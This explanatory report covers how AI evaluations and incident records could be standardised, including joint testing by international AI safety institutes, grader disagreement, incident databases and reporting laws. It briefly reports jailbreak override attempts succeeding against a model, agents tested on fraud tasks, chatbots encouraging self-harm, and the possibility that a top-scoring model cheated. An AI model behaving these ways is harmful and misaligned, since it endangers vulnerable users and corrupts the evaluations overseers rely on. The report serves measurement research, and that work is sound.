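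Psychologists have long measured things like this. Item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school tests, treats the chance that a student answers a question correctly as depending on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Analysts estimate both from the answers. Schools find reading scores useful even though reading ability is not a constant of nature.

METR's method is a version of this that also uses the time humans take to complete each task. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the estimates to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly. METR may therefore have a good scale of software ability with slightly wrong labels in minutes and hours. But the scale depends on the tasks, and a good fit can't show that those tasks resemble the work people are worried about.

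The best candidate for a standard is therefore a narrow measurement, such as how often a specific version of a model succeeds at a fixed set of tasks, using specified software and a fixed amount of effort. If two laboratories got different results, they could find out why. They could also report how much the success rate varies under other reasonable set-ups, much as chemists publish a range for the atomic weight of argon. Unlike argon's range, a model's would depend partly on which set-ups the testers considered reasonable, so they would have to agree on those before anyone saw the results.

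## Do different testers get the same result from the same model?

An international network of AI testers has run three joint tests. Its ten members are the European Union and the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

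The members ran the joint tests mainly to improve their methods rather than to judge the models. The first test showed how much those methods mattered.

### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on two public tests. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 consists of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The institutes wanted practice at testing together, though neither test measures danger and both were probably too easy for the best models.

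| Tester | Maths score (%) | Reading score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the US score, although both teams had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The teams shared their code and the model's answers and found two causes. Their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they fixed both, the scores were 0.2 points apart.

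The reading scores differed because of the prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, which is almost 19 times their combined uncertainty if the ± figures are standard uncertainties. The ± figures are far too small to include the effect of choosing a different prompt.

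Unlike in a key comparison, the teams in this exercise could see each other's scores, and they looked for mistakes because the scores differed. If two teams had made the same mistake, their scores would have agreed and they would have had less reason to look for it.

### Ten languages, mostly one tester

Singapore ran most of the tests for the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Other network members helped with the translations and graded the answers in languages their staff knew. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable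 and 73.7% of the other's.

This exercise provided more evidence about graders than about testers. An AI model also graded the answers, and in six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human graders more than 5% of the time. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%.

Disagreements between human and automated graders matter most when they all go the same way. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people judged 81 unacceptable. The automated grader rejected only 41, all of them among those 81. The model's failure rate was therefore about 20% with human grading and 10% with automated grading. Across the exercise, the most common problem was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The automated grader often passed these answers because of the warning.

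The human graders could see the automated verdicts and knew which model had written each answer. If this influenced them, it probably made the two kinds of grading look more alike than they were.

Human graders also disagreed with each other. The French and English versions of one answer had similar content, but only the French grader thought it detailed enough to act on. Sometimes the right grade depended on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada.

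Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. Japan's team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. A tester who used only English would have overestimated that model's resistance in Japanese.

The UK ran a separate set of cybersecurity tests, with more than 130,000 attempts by Mistral Large. Members had agreed on the prompts and software beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this arrangement with speeding up the review. But only the UK ran these tests, so there are no results from a second tester to compare.

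### Agents and hacking puzzles

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested two models with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, while others were harmless but gave it a chance to leak private information. One model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%.

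Agents were harder to grade than conversations because graders had to follow everything the agent did. Of the two AI models used as automated graders, one disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders counted this as a failure, but the automated graders sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

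The scores also mixed safety with competence. An agent that couldn't operate its tools could fail a harmless task. The Canadian graders found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks half done because they couldn't use the tools, and expected these agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them.

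The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other open-weight models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. They first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and then divided up the tests that changed one setting at a time.

One of these settings was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. On one set of puzzles, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because two other settings stopped it from choosing very unlikely words. (The closing summary switches the two models, but the detailed analysis consistently shows the decline in Model E.) Two testers could therefore use the same temperature and still get different amounts of randomness.

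Several other changes mattered less than the testers expected. Models solved almost no more puzzles with a limit of 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) than with 2.5 million. Model E often used up its limit by repeating itself. The token result probably won't hold for every model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since found that raising computing limits does change agents' measured ability.

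Taking away one of the models' tools had no significant effect on success overall, because the models usually worked around it. On one set of puzzles, though, Model F used 120 times as many tokens without its tool for running Python code. A tester with a tight token limit might have seen a much larger drop in success.

Some failures came from the test itself. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, although a better model might have worked around many of these faults.

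### How close is this to a key comparison?

None of the three exercises had all the main features of a key comparison.

| Feature | Key comparison | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common object | Yes | One open-weight model | Open-weight models | Mostly open-weight models |
| Several testers measure it | Yes | Three | Mostly one, with repeats in two languages | One for fraud and leaks, three for hacking |
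| Blind reporting | Yes | No | No, graders could see automated verdicts | Partly, with automated verdicts kept off the main grading sheet |
| Stated uncertainty | Required | Two of three testers | Single runs | Hacking tests only |
| Reference value | Usually | No | No | No |
| Published deviations | Yes | Scores for each tester | Results mainly by language | No scores for each tester |

The first exercise, which was also the simplest, came closest to comparing testers directly. Three institutes measured the same model separately, and the network published each institute's score, including the one Singapore later corrected. The third exercise had a shared baseline that could have allowed the same comparison, but Seah and colleagues report the baseline results by model, not by tester.

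The later approach saves time and avoids trivial differences in software. But, as with key comparisons, a mistake in a shared method can go unnoticed. When one institute runs a test for everyone, the other members see its result but don't learn whether they would have got the same one themselves.

### What the members have agreed on

In December 2025, members met researchers and companies in San Diego to discuss what good testing requires. CAISI, which hosted the talks, called the result a "preliminary consensus". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in early 2026, lists the points of agreement. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state uncertainties. They should also check the records of what the model did, and consider different languages and cultures.

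The members hadn't settled how much to publish when details could help someone misuse a model, or how flexible report templates should be. They were also unsure what testers with little money should do first, whether every test needs a theory of how harm would happen, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

In July 2026 the network released its first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members had also written papers on three of the open questions. Canada's institute, for example, argued for being as open as possible while withholding dangerous data and jailbreak details.

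The best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), recommends always scoring every model the same way. It allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of, since a prompt that works badly for one model is a poor measure of its ability.

Testers who adjust their prompts must do so on different questions from those they use for the final score. Otherwise, they may find a prompt that happens to suit those questions. As a rough guide, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final score. This makes the final score of a small test imprecise. With 100 questions, 25 might remain for scoring, and a score of about 50% would then have a standard uncertainty of about 10 percentage points.

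The document also warns that the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. A company might compress the model's parameters to reduce computation (quantisation), or limit how much text it can process at once. Testers should record such details and first run a few questions to check that their results broadly match scores published by the developer or others.

That check could catch a badly installed model, but it makes the result less independent. A tester who looks for errors only when the scores disagree will tend to fix the ones that cause disagreement and miss the ones that bring the score closer to the developer's. Testers could avoid this by checking the installation on one test, then running the comparison on another without seeing the developer's score.

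The guidance deals mainly with automatically graded tests of capability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, experiments on how much the model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents, although the network plans to focus on agents next.

### A worked example with five testers

A proper comparison could start with an open-weight model that nobody changes. Five testers would each download the same file and draw 400 tasks at random from a large private collection. They would use the same scoring rule but choose their own prompts, tools and token limits. Each would send its result to a coordinator before seeing the others' results.

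If a model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard uncertainty from sampling is

$$u(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a success rate of 50% on 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Another 400 tasks from the same collection would usually give a result within about 5 points of the true rate.

In this invented example, the coordinator first checks whether all five results are consistent. They aren't, because chi-squared is more than 30, and it would average about 4 for consistent results. The coordinator then follows a rule that everyone accepted in advance and bases the reference value on the largest group of results that agree, which are those from testers 1 to 4. The reference value is 50.4%.

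| Tester | Successes out of 400 | Success rate (%) | Standard uncertainty | Deviation from reference | Expanded uncertainty of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50.0 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 208 | 52.0 | 2.5 | +1.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 194 | 48.5 | 2.5 | −1.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 204 | 51.0 | 2.5 | +0.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 262 | 65.5 | 2.4 | +15.1 | 5.4 |

Tester 5's result is 15.1 points above the reference value, nearly three times the expanded uncertainty of 5.4 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. Tester 5 might have made a mistake, or it might have been better at getting the model to perform.

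To find out, testers 1 and 5 exchange set-ups and run 400 new tasks each. Tester 1 gets 64.0% with tester 5's set-up, and tester 5 gets 51.5% with tester 1's. Tester 5's set-up produces the higher score even when tester 1 uses it. Tester 5 gave the model a better tool for finding errors in its code and ten times as many tokens, and spent two weeks improving the prompt on separate practice tasks.

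The five original results have a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Sampling accounts for about 2.5 of these, and because independent uncertainties add as squares, differences in set-up account for about

$$\sqrt{6.9^2 - 2.5^2} \approx 6.4$$

This estimate is rough, since nearly all of it comes from one tester, but it shows why running more tasks wouldn't help much. If every tester ran 1,600 tasks instead of 400, the sampling uncertainty would halve, but the standard deviation of the results would fall only from about 6.9 points to 6.5.

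### Why the highest score may matter most

Results that are too high and too low are equally suspicious in a key comparison, but not when testers are measuring what a model can do. If the model really succeeded on about 65% of tasks with tester 5's set-up, it can do at least that well. The other four testers' results show only that their set-ups elicited less of its ability.

CODATA would usually keep all five results and enlarge their uncertainties, which would give an average of about 53% with a wide margin. That might be a fair summary of what testers typically find, but it would be a bad guide to what a determined attacker could achieve with the model, because an attacker can also look for a better set-up.

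But the highest score needs more checking than the others. The model may have cheated, or the scoring software may have accepted wrong answers. Luck also raises the highest score. If all five testers had a true success rate of 50%, the highest of their scores would be about 3 points too high on average. Repeating the best set-up on new tasks removes this bias, which is one reason the 64.0% in the example is valuable. A sixth tester might still do better, so even a confirmed result is only a lower limit on the model's ability.

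The average is more useful for judging how well a model usually performs for its customers. The network's guidance similarly recommends average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

A comparison of AI testers could therefore have two parts. In the first, all testers would use the same fixed set-up, and their results would give a reference value like that of a key comparison. The scores should agree to within sampling uncertainty, and a tester whose score didn't would need to look for a mistake. In the second, each tester would try to get the best performance it could from the model, and the coordinator would publish each tester's score, method, and the time and money spent. This part would give a highest confirmed score, which later testers could raise.

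### Open-weight models as reference objects

A downloaded model has some advantages over a travelling weight. Every tester can have an identical copy at the same time, and can check that it matches by computing the file's digital fingerprint. The copy won't wear out or break in the post. The first joint exercise took only about two months.

Testers can also avoid contamination more easily with a frozen model, because tasks written after its release stay new to it even if they leak onto the internet.

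Testers can get different answers from identical model files, even when they use the same software and prompt format. Setting the temperature to zero should remove deliberate randomness, but answers can still vary with how the computer groups requests. Testers could measure this variation by running the same tasks several times.

The biggest limitation of comparing testers on open-weight models is that these models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. A tester could agree with everyone else about an old open-weight model and still miss much of what a new closed model can do, because the new model may need different tools and prompts. Agreement should therefore count only for similar models and similar kinds of task. Downloaded models also don't include the safeguards that a company runs on its own servers, such as filters and monitors. To compare tests of these safeguards,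 several testers would need access to the same version of the company's system, and the company would have to keep it unchanged until they finished.

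## Can AI incidents be recorded to a common definition?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Incident records describe past events, so compiling them doesn't require people to choose test questions or elicit a model's abilities, but people still have to agree on what to record. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a trial service in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. No passengers or crew were hurt. The event is number 1825 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of such cases.

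To record this event in the same way, two people would need the same definition of an AI incident and the same threshold of harm, so that they agreed on whether a crash without injuries counts. They would need a rule about cause, since the city was still investigating and a human driver might also have hit the wall. They would also need a rule for merging duplicate reports, so that the city's notice, a newspaper article and a later investigation counted as one event. Anyone judging whether these buses were dangerous would also need a measure of exposure, such as the distance they had driven.

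### Two databases

AIID and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, are among the best-known incident databases.

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | OECD |
| Source of reports | People submit news articles, court filings and other documents | A news-monitoring company supplies groups of articles |
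| Who classifies them | Human editors | AI models |
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Actual harm to which an AI system directly or indirectly led |
| Danger without harm | An incident if harm was narrowly avoided, otherwise an "issue" | A "hazard" |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 | About 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026 |

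AIID gets most of its submissions from a small group of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had made 4,932. The OECD's system works on a much larger scale, with a supplier that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the summaries.

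The OECD's total is almost ten times as large as AIID's, partly because it includes hazards as well as incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two earlier in 2026, the OECD had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while AIID had 1,460 incidents.

The two organisations also treat cause differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells AIID's editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The OECD's definition has no such test, but it lists the kinds of harm that qualify: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

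The OECD wants other organisations to use its terms, and its *AI Incidents* calls for globally consistent reporting. The OECD has published a common reporting framework, which lists the details every report should contain, and its monitor already fills in some of them, such as the country, the industry and the people affected. But the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to cover, so two countries could adopt the same definitions and still collect different sets of events.

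### One event under two definitions

In September 2026, researchers showed that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in voting equipment in the US state of Georgia to match voters to their ballots. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists this as an incident. Its explanation, written by an AI model, is that the harm is real because the researchers had demonstrated the flaw and others could exploit it.

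Under AIID's rules, the event would probably not count as an incident. Its guide normally excludes demonstrations of a security flaw unless someone has used the flaw to do harm or nearly done so. An editor would also ask whether someone could have matched the ballots just as easily without AI. The guide allows exceptions, so an editor might record the event as an incident if the researchers had exposed how real people voted. Otherwise, the editor would classify it as an issue.

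The definitions explain only part of this difference. A flaw that others could exploit sounds more like the OECD's own definition of a hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. A human reading the same definition might well have labeled the flaw a hazard.

A failed scam could produce the opposite result. Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. Atherton and McGregor count this as near harm, so it belongs in AIID as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions it would probably be a hazard, because nobody lost money. If the voice software had detected the fraud and shut down, AIID's editors usually wouldn't count it as an incident either, because they don't treat a built-in safeguard that works as a near miss.

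### When are two reports the same event?

The OECD's monitor can add news articles to an existing event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the system is likely to treat later articles as separate events. The software checks for similar older entries before adding a new one, but it misses some duplicates.

The four-day limit matters for lawsuits, which can take years. In September 2026 the monitor listed Iowa's plan for spending a settlement with Meta as a separate incident, on the grounds that Meta's recommendation systems had harmed teenagers. AIID's editors would normally treat a settlement as a later stage of the original incident.

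Mengesha and colleagues found how much this can matter when they searched for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. AIID returned 12 matches for the same year, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three described broader patterns.

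Merging too many records is also a mistake. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC. They grouped similar records dated within 45 days of each other and used an AI model to identify which ones described the same event. They told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This produced 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. The rule is sensible, but it makes the total more likely to be too high than too low.

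Even a perfect merging rule would not settle how to count a recurring fault. In 2022 the AI Incident Database introduced "variants" for new events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. If a chatbot gives a thousand people the same dangerous advice, an editor could record one incident with many variants or a thousand incidents.

### Do people label the same incident alike?

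Raw agreement is a poor measure of whether two people apply a definition in the same way, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compared AI-generated labels with one person's for 100 incidents. The question was whether each incident involved relying too much on AI. The labels agreed in 78% of cases, and both the person and the AI models answered yes 37% of the time. By chance alone, they would have agreed on about $0.37^2 + 0.63^2 = 0.53$ of the cases, so kappa was

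$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.53}{1 - 0.53} \approx 0.53$$

This means they achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chance.

People don't always agree with each other much more closely. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two team members independently code incidents involving children and checked their agreement on 150 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. By convention, researchers want an alpha above 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Kappa was 0.58 for whether an unconfirmed harm was a plausible worst case. Some of the hardest decisions were about blame, such as whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously.

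Detailed instructions may make labels more consistent. Allmendinger and colleagues gave an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, a long codebook with rules for borderline cases, and its labels for 100 incidents agreed with a person's at a kappa of 0.92. Its labels also agreed well with those of a smaller Claude model on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90), but less consistently on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

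These studies mostly tested how to label events that someone had already accepted as incidents. Deciding whether to accept an event may be harder. *RiskNet* (2026) tested software that selects news reports for a new dataset. Of the reports the software kept, 90% described relevant events, but it missed 24% of the reports it should have kept. A useful next study would give AIID's editors and the OECD's system the same few hundred news stories and compare which ones each accepted.

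### Why counts are not rates

The number of recorded incidents depends on at least three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{share recorded}$$

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise because more people are using AI, because each use has become more dangerous, or because journalists and editors are paying more attention.

The share of incidents recorded can change for reasons unrelated to AI. AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports about AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election had prompted a search through older local coverage. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

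News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic harm to people who can speak up, especially in English. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral with a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes. Someone has to notice the second kind of harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell a journalist before a database can pick it up. Even if each of those four steps had an 80% chance of happening, databases would miss about 59% of such events.

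OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each topic's share of media coverage, which avoids presenting counts as rates. However, a topic's share can fall because something else was in the news.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots respond harmfully when users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They defined exposure as the number of such conversations with American users, and harm as the number in which the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them.

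| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated harm rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of records rose sixfold and the estimated number of harmful responses rose by two thirds, but their estimated rate fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at AIID would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to people in distress.

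These estimates are weak, though. The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessments of its own models, and Mengesha and colleagues assumed that these would hold for every company's chatbots. When they allowed for uncertainty, the probability that exposure had risen while the rate fell was only 59%.

### A case with a known denominator

Robotaxis are easier to measure because companies know how far they have driven. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

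AIID can't produce a figure like this. At least six of the incidents it added between May and July involved Waymo, and two involved its competitor Zoox. These counts don't show which company's cars are safer, because they don't account for how far each company's cars drove or how closely reporters covered them.

Waymo's comparison has limits too. The company carried it out itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. It also covers only injury crashes, so it would not include other incidents reported in AIID, such as Waymo cars obstructing an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin and entering closed freeway construction zones. A good safety record needs both rates to measure how common known harms are and individual reports to identify harms that nobody thought to count.

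Aviation has counted both deaths and passenger miles for decades. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Most AI systems have no obvious equivalent of a passenger mile. Exposure to a chatbot could be measured in users, conversations or hours, and the choice could change which chatbot looked safest. Companies usually hold these figures and don't have to publish them.

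### What the law requires

Some developers now have a legal duty to report incidents, or soon will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Mengesha and colleagues say both laws cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

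The EU's AI Act covers many more organisations. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The EU's list of harms resembles the OECD's but sets a higher threshold. For example, harm to health or property must be serious. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

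The definitions therefore don't match each other or those of the public databases. For example, prosecutors in Taiwan accused a romance scam ring of using AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. AIID records this as one incident. A similar scam in California would meet the American laws' definitions only if it involved a frontier developer's model and caused harm on a far larger scale.

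Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in the two American laws to make individual reports public, and no EU body with a mandate to combine or publish the European reports. A developer might have to report one event to California, New York and the EU under three definitions, and a researcher might never learn of it.

### What software security did

Almost everyone in software security uses a common record, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names the list as an inspiration for AIID.

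MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run the list since 1999, but hundreds of software companies, security firms and national response teams also assign numbers to flaws, each for an agreed set of products. Companies use the numbers mainly because their suppliers, customers and security tools do. With shared numbers, a technician can tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw.

The CVE system avoids two difficult problems. A CVE number identifies a flaw without rating how dangerous it is, because a separate scoring system does that. A numbering authority can also reserve a number while the details are secret, then publish them once a fix is ready.

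MITRE is nongovernmental, but the US government pays for the list. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. Meanwhile, members of the programme's board announced a foundation to make the programme less dependent on one government, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May. The list's funding was insecure even though almost everyone used it, and the obvious remedy of adding more operators risked giving the same flaw several numbers.

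### Are incidents the easiest part to standardise?

There is a good case that AI incidents can be recorded to a common definition. An incident has a date, a place and usually some documents, such as a court filing, that several people can read without changing what happened. Giving each incident a common number would require much less agreement than rating its danger on a common scale. An incident body could number events and leave others to argue about cause and severity, just as IUPAC kept the naming of elements separate from the question of who had discovered them.

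Getting the evidence is the harder problem. A software company can publish a flaw and tell its customers how to fix it, but an AI company that publishes an incident may have no fix to offer, and its account could help someone sue it. The most useful evidence, such as the full conversation before a suicide, may also be private.

Listed companies in the United States must tell investors about risks that matter financially and can be liable for misleading statements, so their filings give some idea of what companies disclose when they have to think about liability. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. In half of the cases, the filings before and after the incident didn't mention even the general type of risk. This suggests that voluntary reporting would miss many incidents.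 It doesn't show that the companies broke the law, because many incidents are too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

Confidential reporting would make companies more willing to describe what went wrong, but publicity has benefits too. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

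A system modelled on CVE could combine confidential reporting with some public disclosure. A regulator that received a confidential report could reserve an ID number for the incident and publish the date, the type of AI system and the type of harm, while withholding names and conversations. AIID and the OECD could attach the same number to any news coverage to prevent double counting. If only a handful of developers have to report, even those details might identify the company, so the regulator would sometimes have to delay publication. The records would cover only reported events, and calculating a rate from them would still require figures on how much people use each AI system.

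## Who writes AI evaluation standards now, and what makes anyone follow them?

A company can already pay an auditor to certify that it manages AI responsibly. The auditor works from ISO/IEC 42001, a documentary standard that covers matters such as the company's AI policy and how it handles risk. But the certificate doesn't show how often the company's chatbot gives harmful answers. MLCommons (2026), a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, points out that the standard doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. MLCommons is right about this gap, though it has an interest in pointing it out because it offers such measurements itself.

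Most organisations that write AI standards produce management rules like these or general guidance on testing. MLCommons is unusual because it produces a complete test.

| Maker | What it produces | Who decides | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Vocabulary, management requirements, guidance | National standards bodies, by vote | Nongovernmental, though many members are state bodies |
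| MLCommons | A safety test with questions, a grader and grades | An open working group, by consensus | Nongovernmental, with companies heavily involved |
| NIST, including CAISI | Voluntary frameworks, research and its own tests | Agency staff, who invite comments | Part of the US government |
| NPL in Britain and LNE in France | Measurement methods and testing services | Each laboratory | State-backed |

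### Committees and laboratories

An SC 42 draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The committee's work includes a core vocabulary for AI, guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the firms that certify how companies manage AI.

The committee is now working with ISO's conformity assessment committee on ISO/IEC 42007, which will advise people who design schemes for checking AI systems. *International Standards on AI*, an overview from OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legally regulated measurements, lists 3 November 2026 as the deadline for national bodies to comment on the draft. The standard is a "high-level framework", so scheme designers would probably still have to find the tests elsewhere. ISO's software testing series includes a specification that describes metrics for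 AI, but two testers can use the same metric with different questions.

*AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), notes that ISO, NIST, the OECD and others define risk, control and evidence in ways that only partly overlap. It suggests mapping their terms into one open glossary, which the standards bodies would then check.

NIST, CAISI's parent, is America's national metrology institute. The government's AI Action Plan puts NIST in charge of developing the science of AI measurement. NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary and sets out a process for dealing with risk. Keller and colleagues list questions that CAISI considers open, including two that a standard for AI safety evaluation would have to answer: how to combine the results of different evaluations and what a report should contain.

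Other metrology laboratories have been cautious. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that these laboratories could supply reference data and methods for calculating uncertainty. But NPL admits that metrologists are slow because they are thorough, and that they have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. It also thinks most metrologists lack expertise in AI's social effects. Much of NPL's AI work concerns systems that interpret measurements, such as heart traces, breast scans and pollen samples. Its experience in calculating uncertainty is useful, but this work is very different from testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon.

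NPL thinks ongoing conformity assessment of AI is probably outside a metrology laboratory's remit. LNE has gone further and certified companies' AI development processes since 2021. At a workshop for laboratory directors, Agnès Delaborde of LNE spoke about the importance of certifying AI models, according to BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology*.

### How AILuminate works

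MLCommons grew out of a community that measured the speed of AI hardware. In *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons*, which announced Google's support for the group's safety work, Sinha and Croak (2023) compared safety benchmarks to the five-star ratings that car manufacturers advertise. That work led to AILuminate, which MLCommons developed with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The foundation is a nonprofit owned by a government agency, so even AILuminate isn't entirely nongovernmental.

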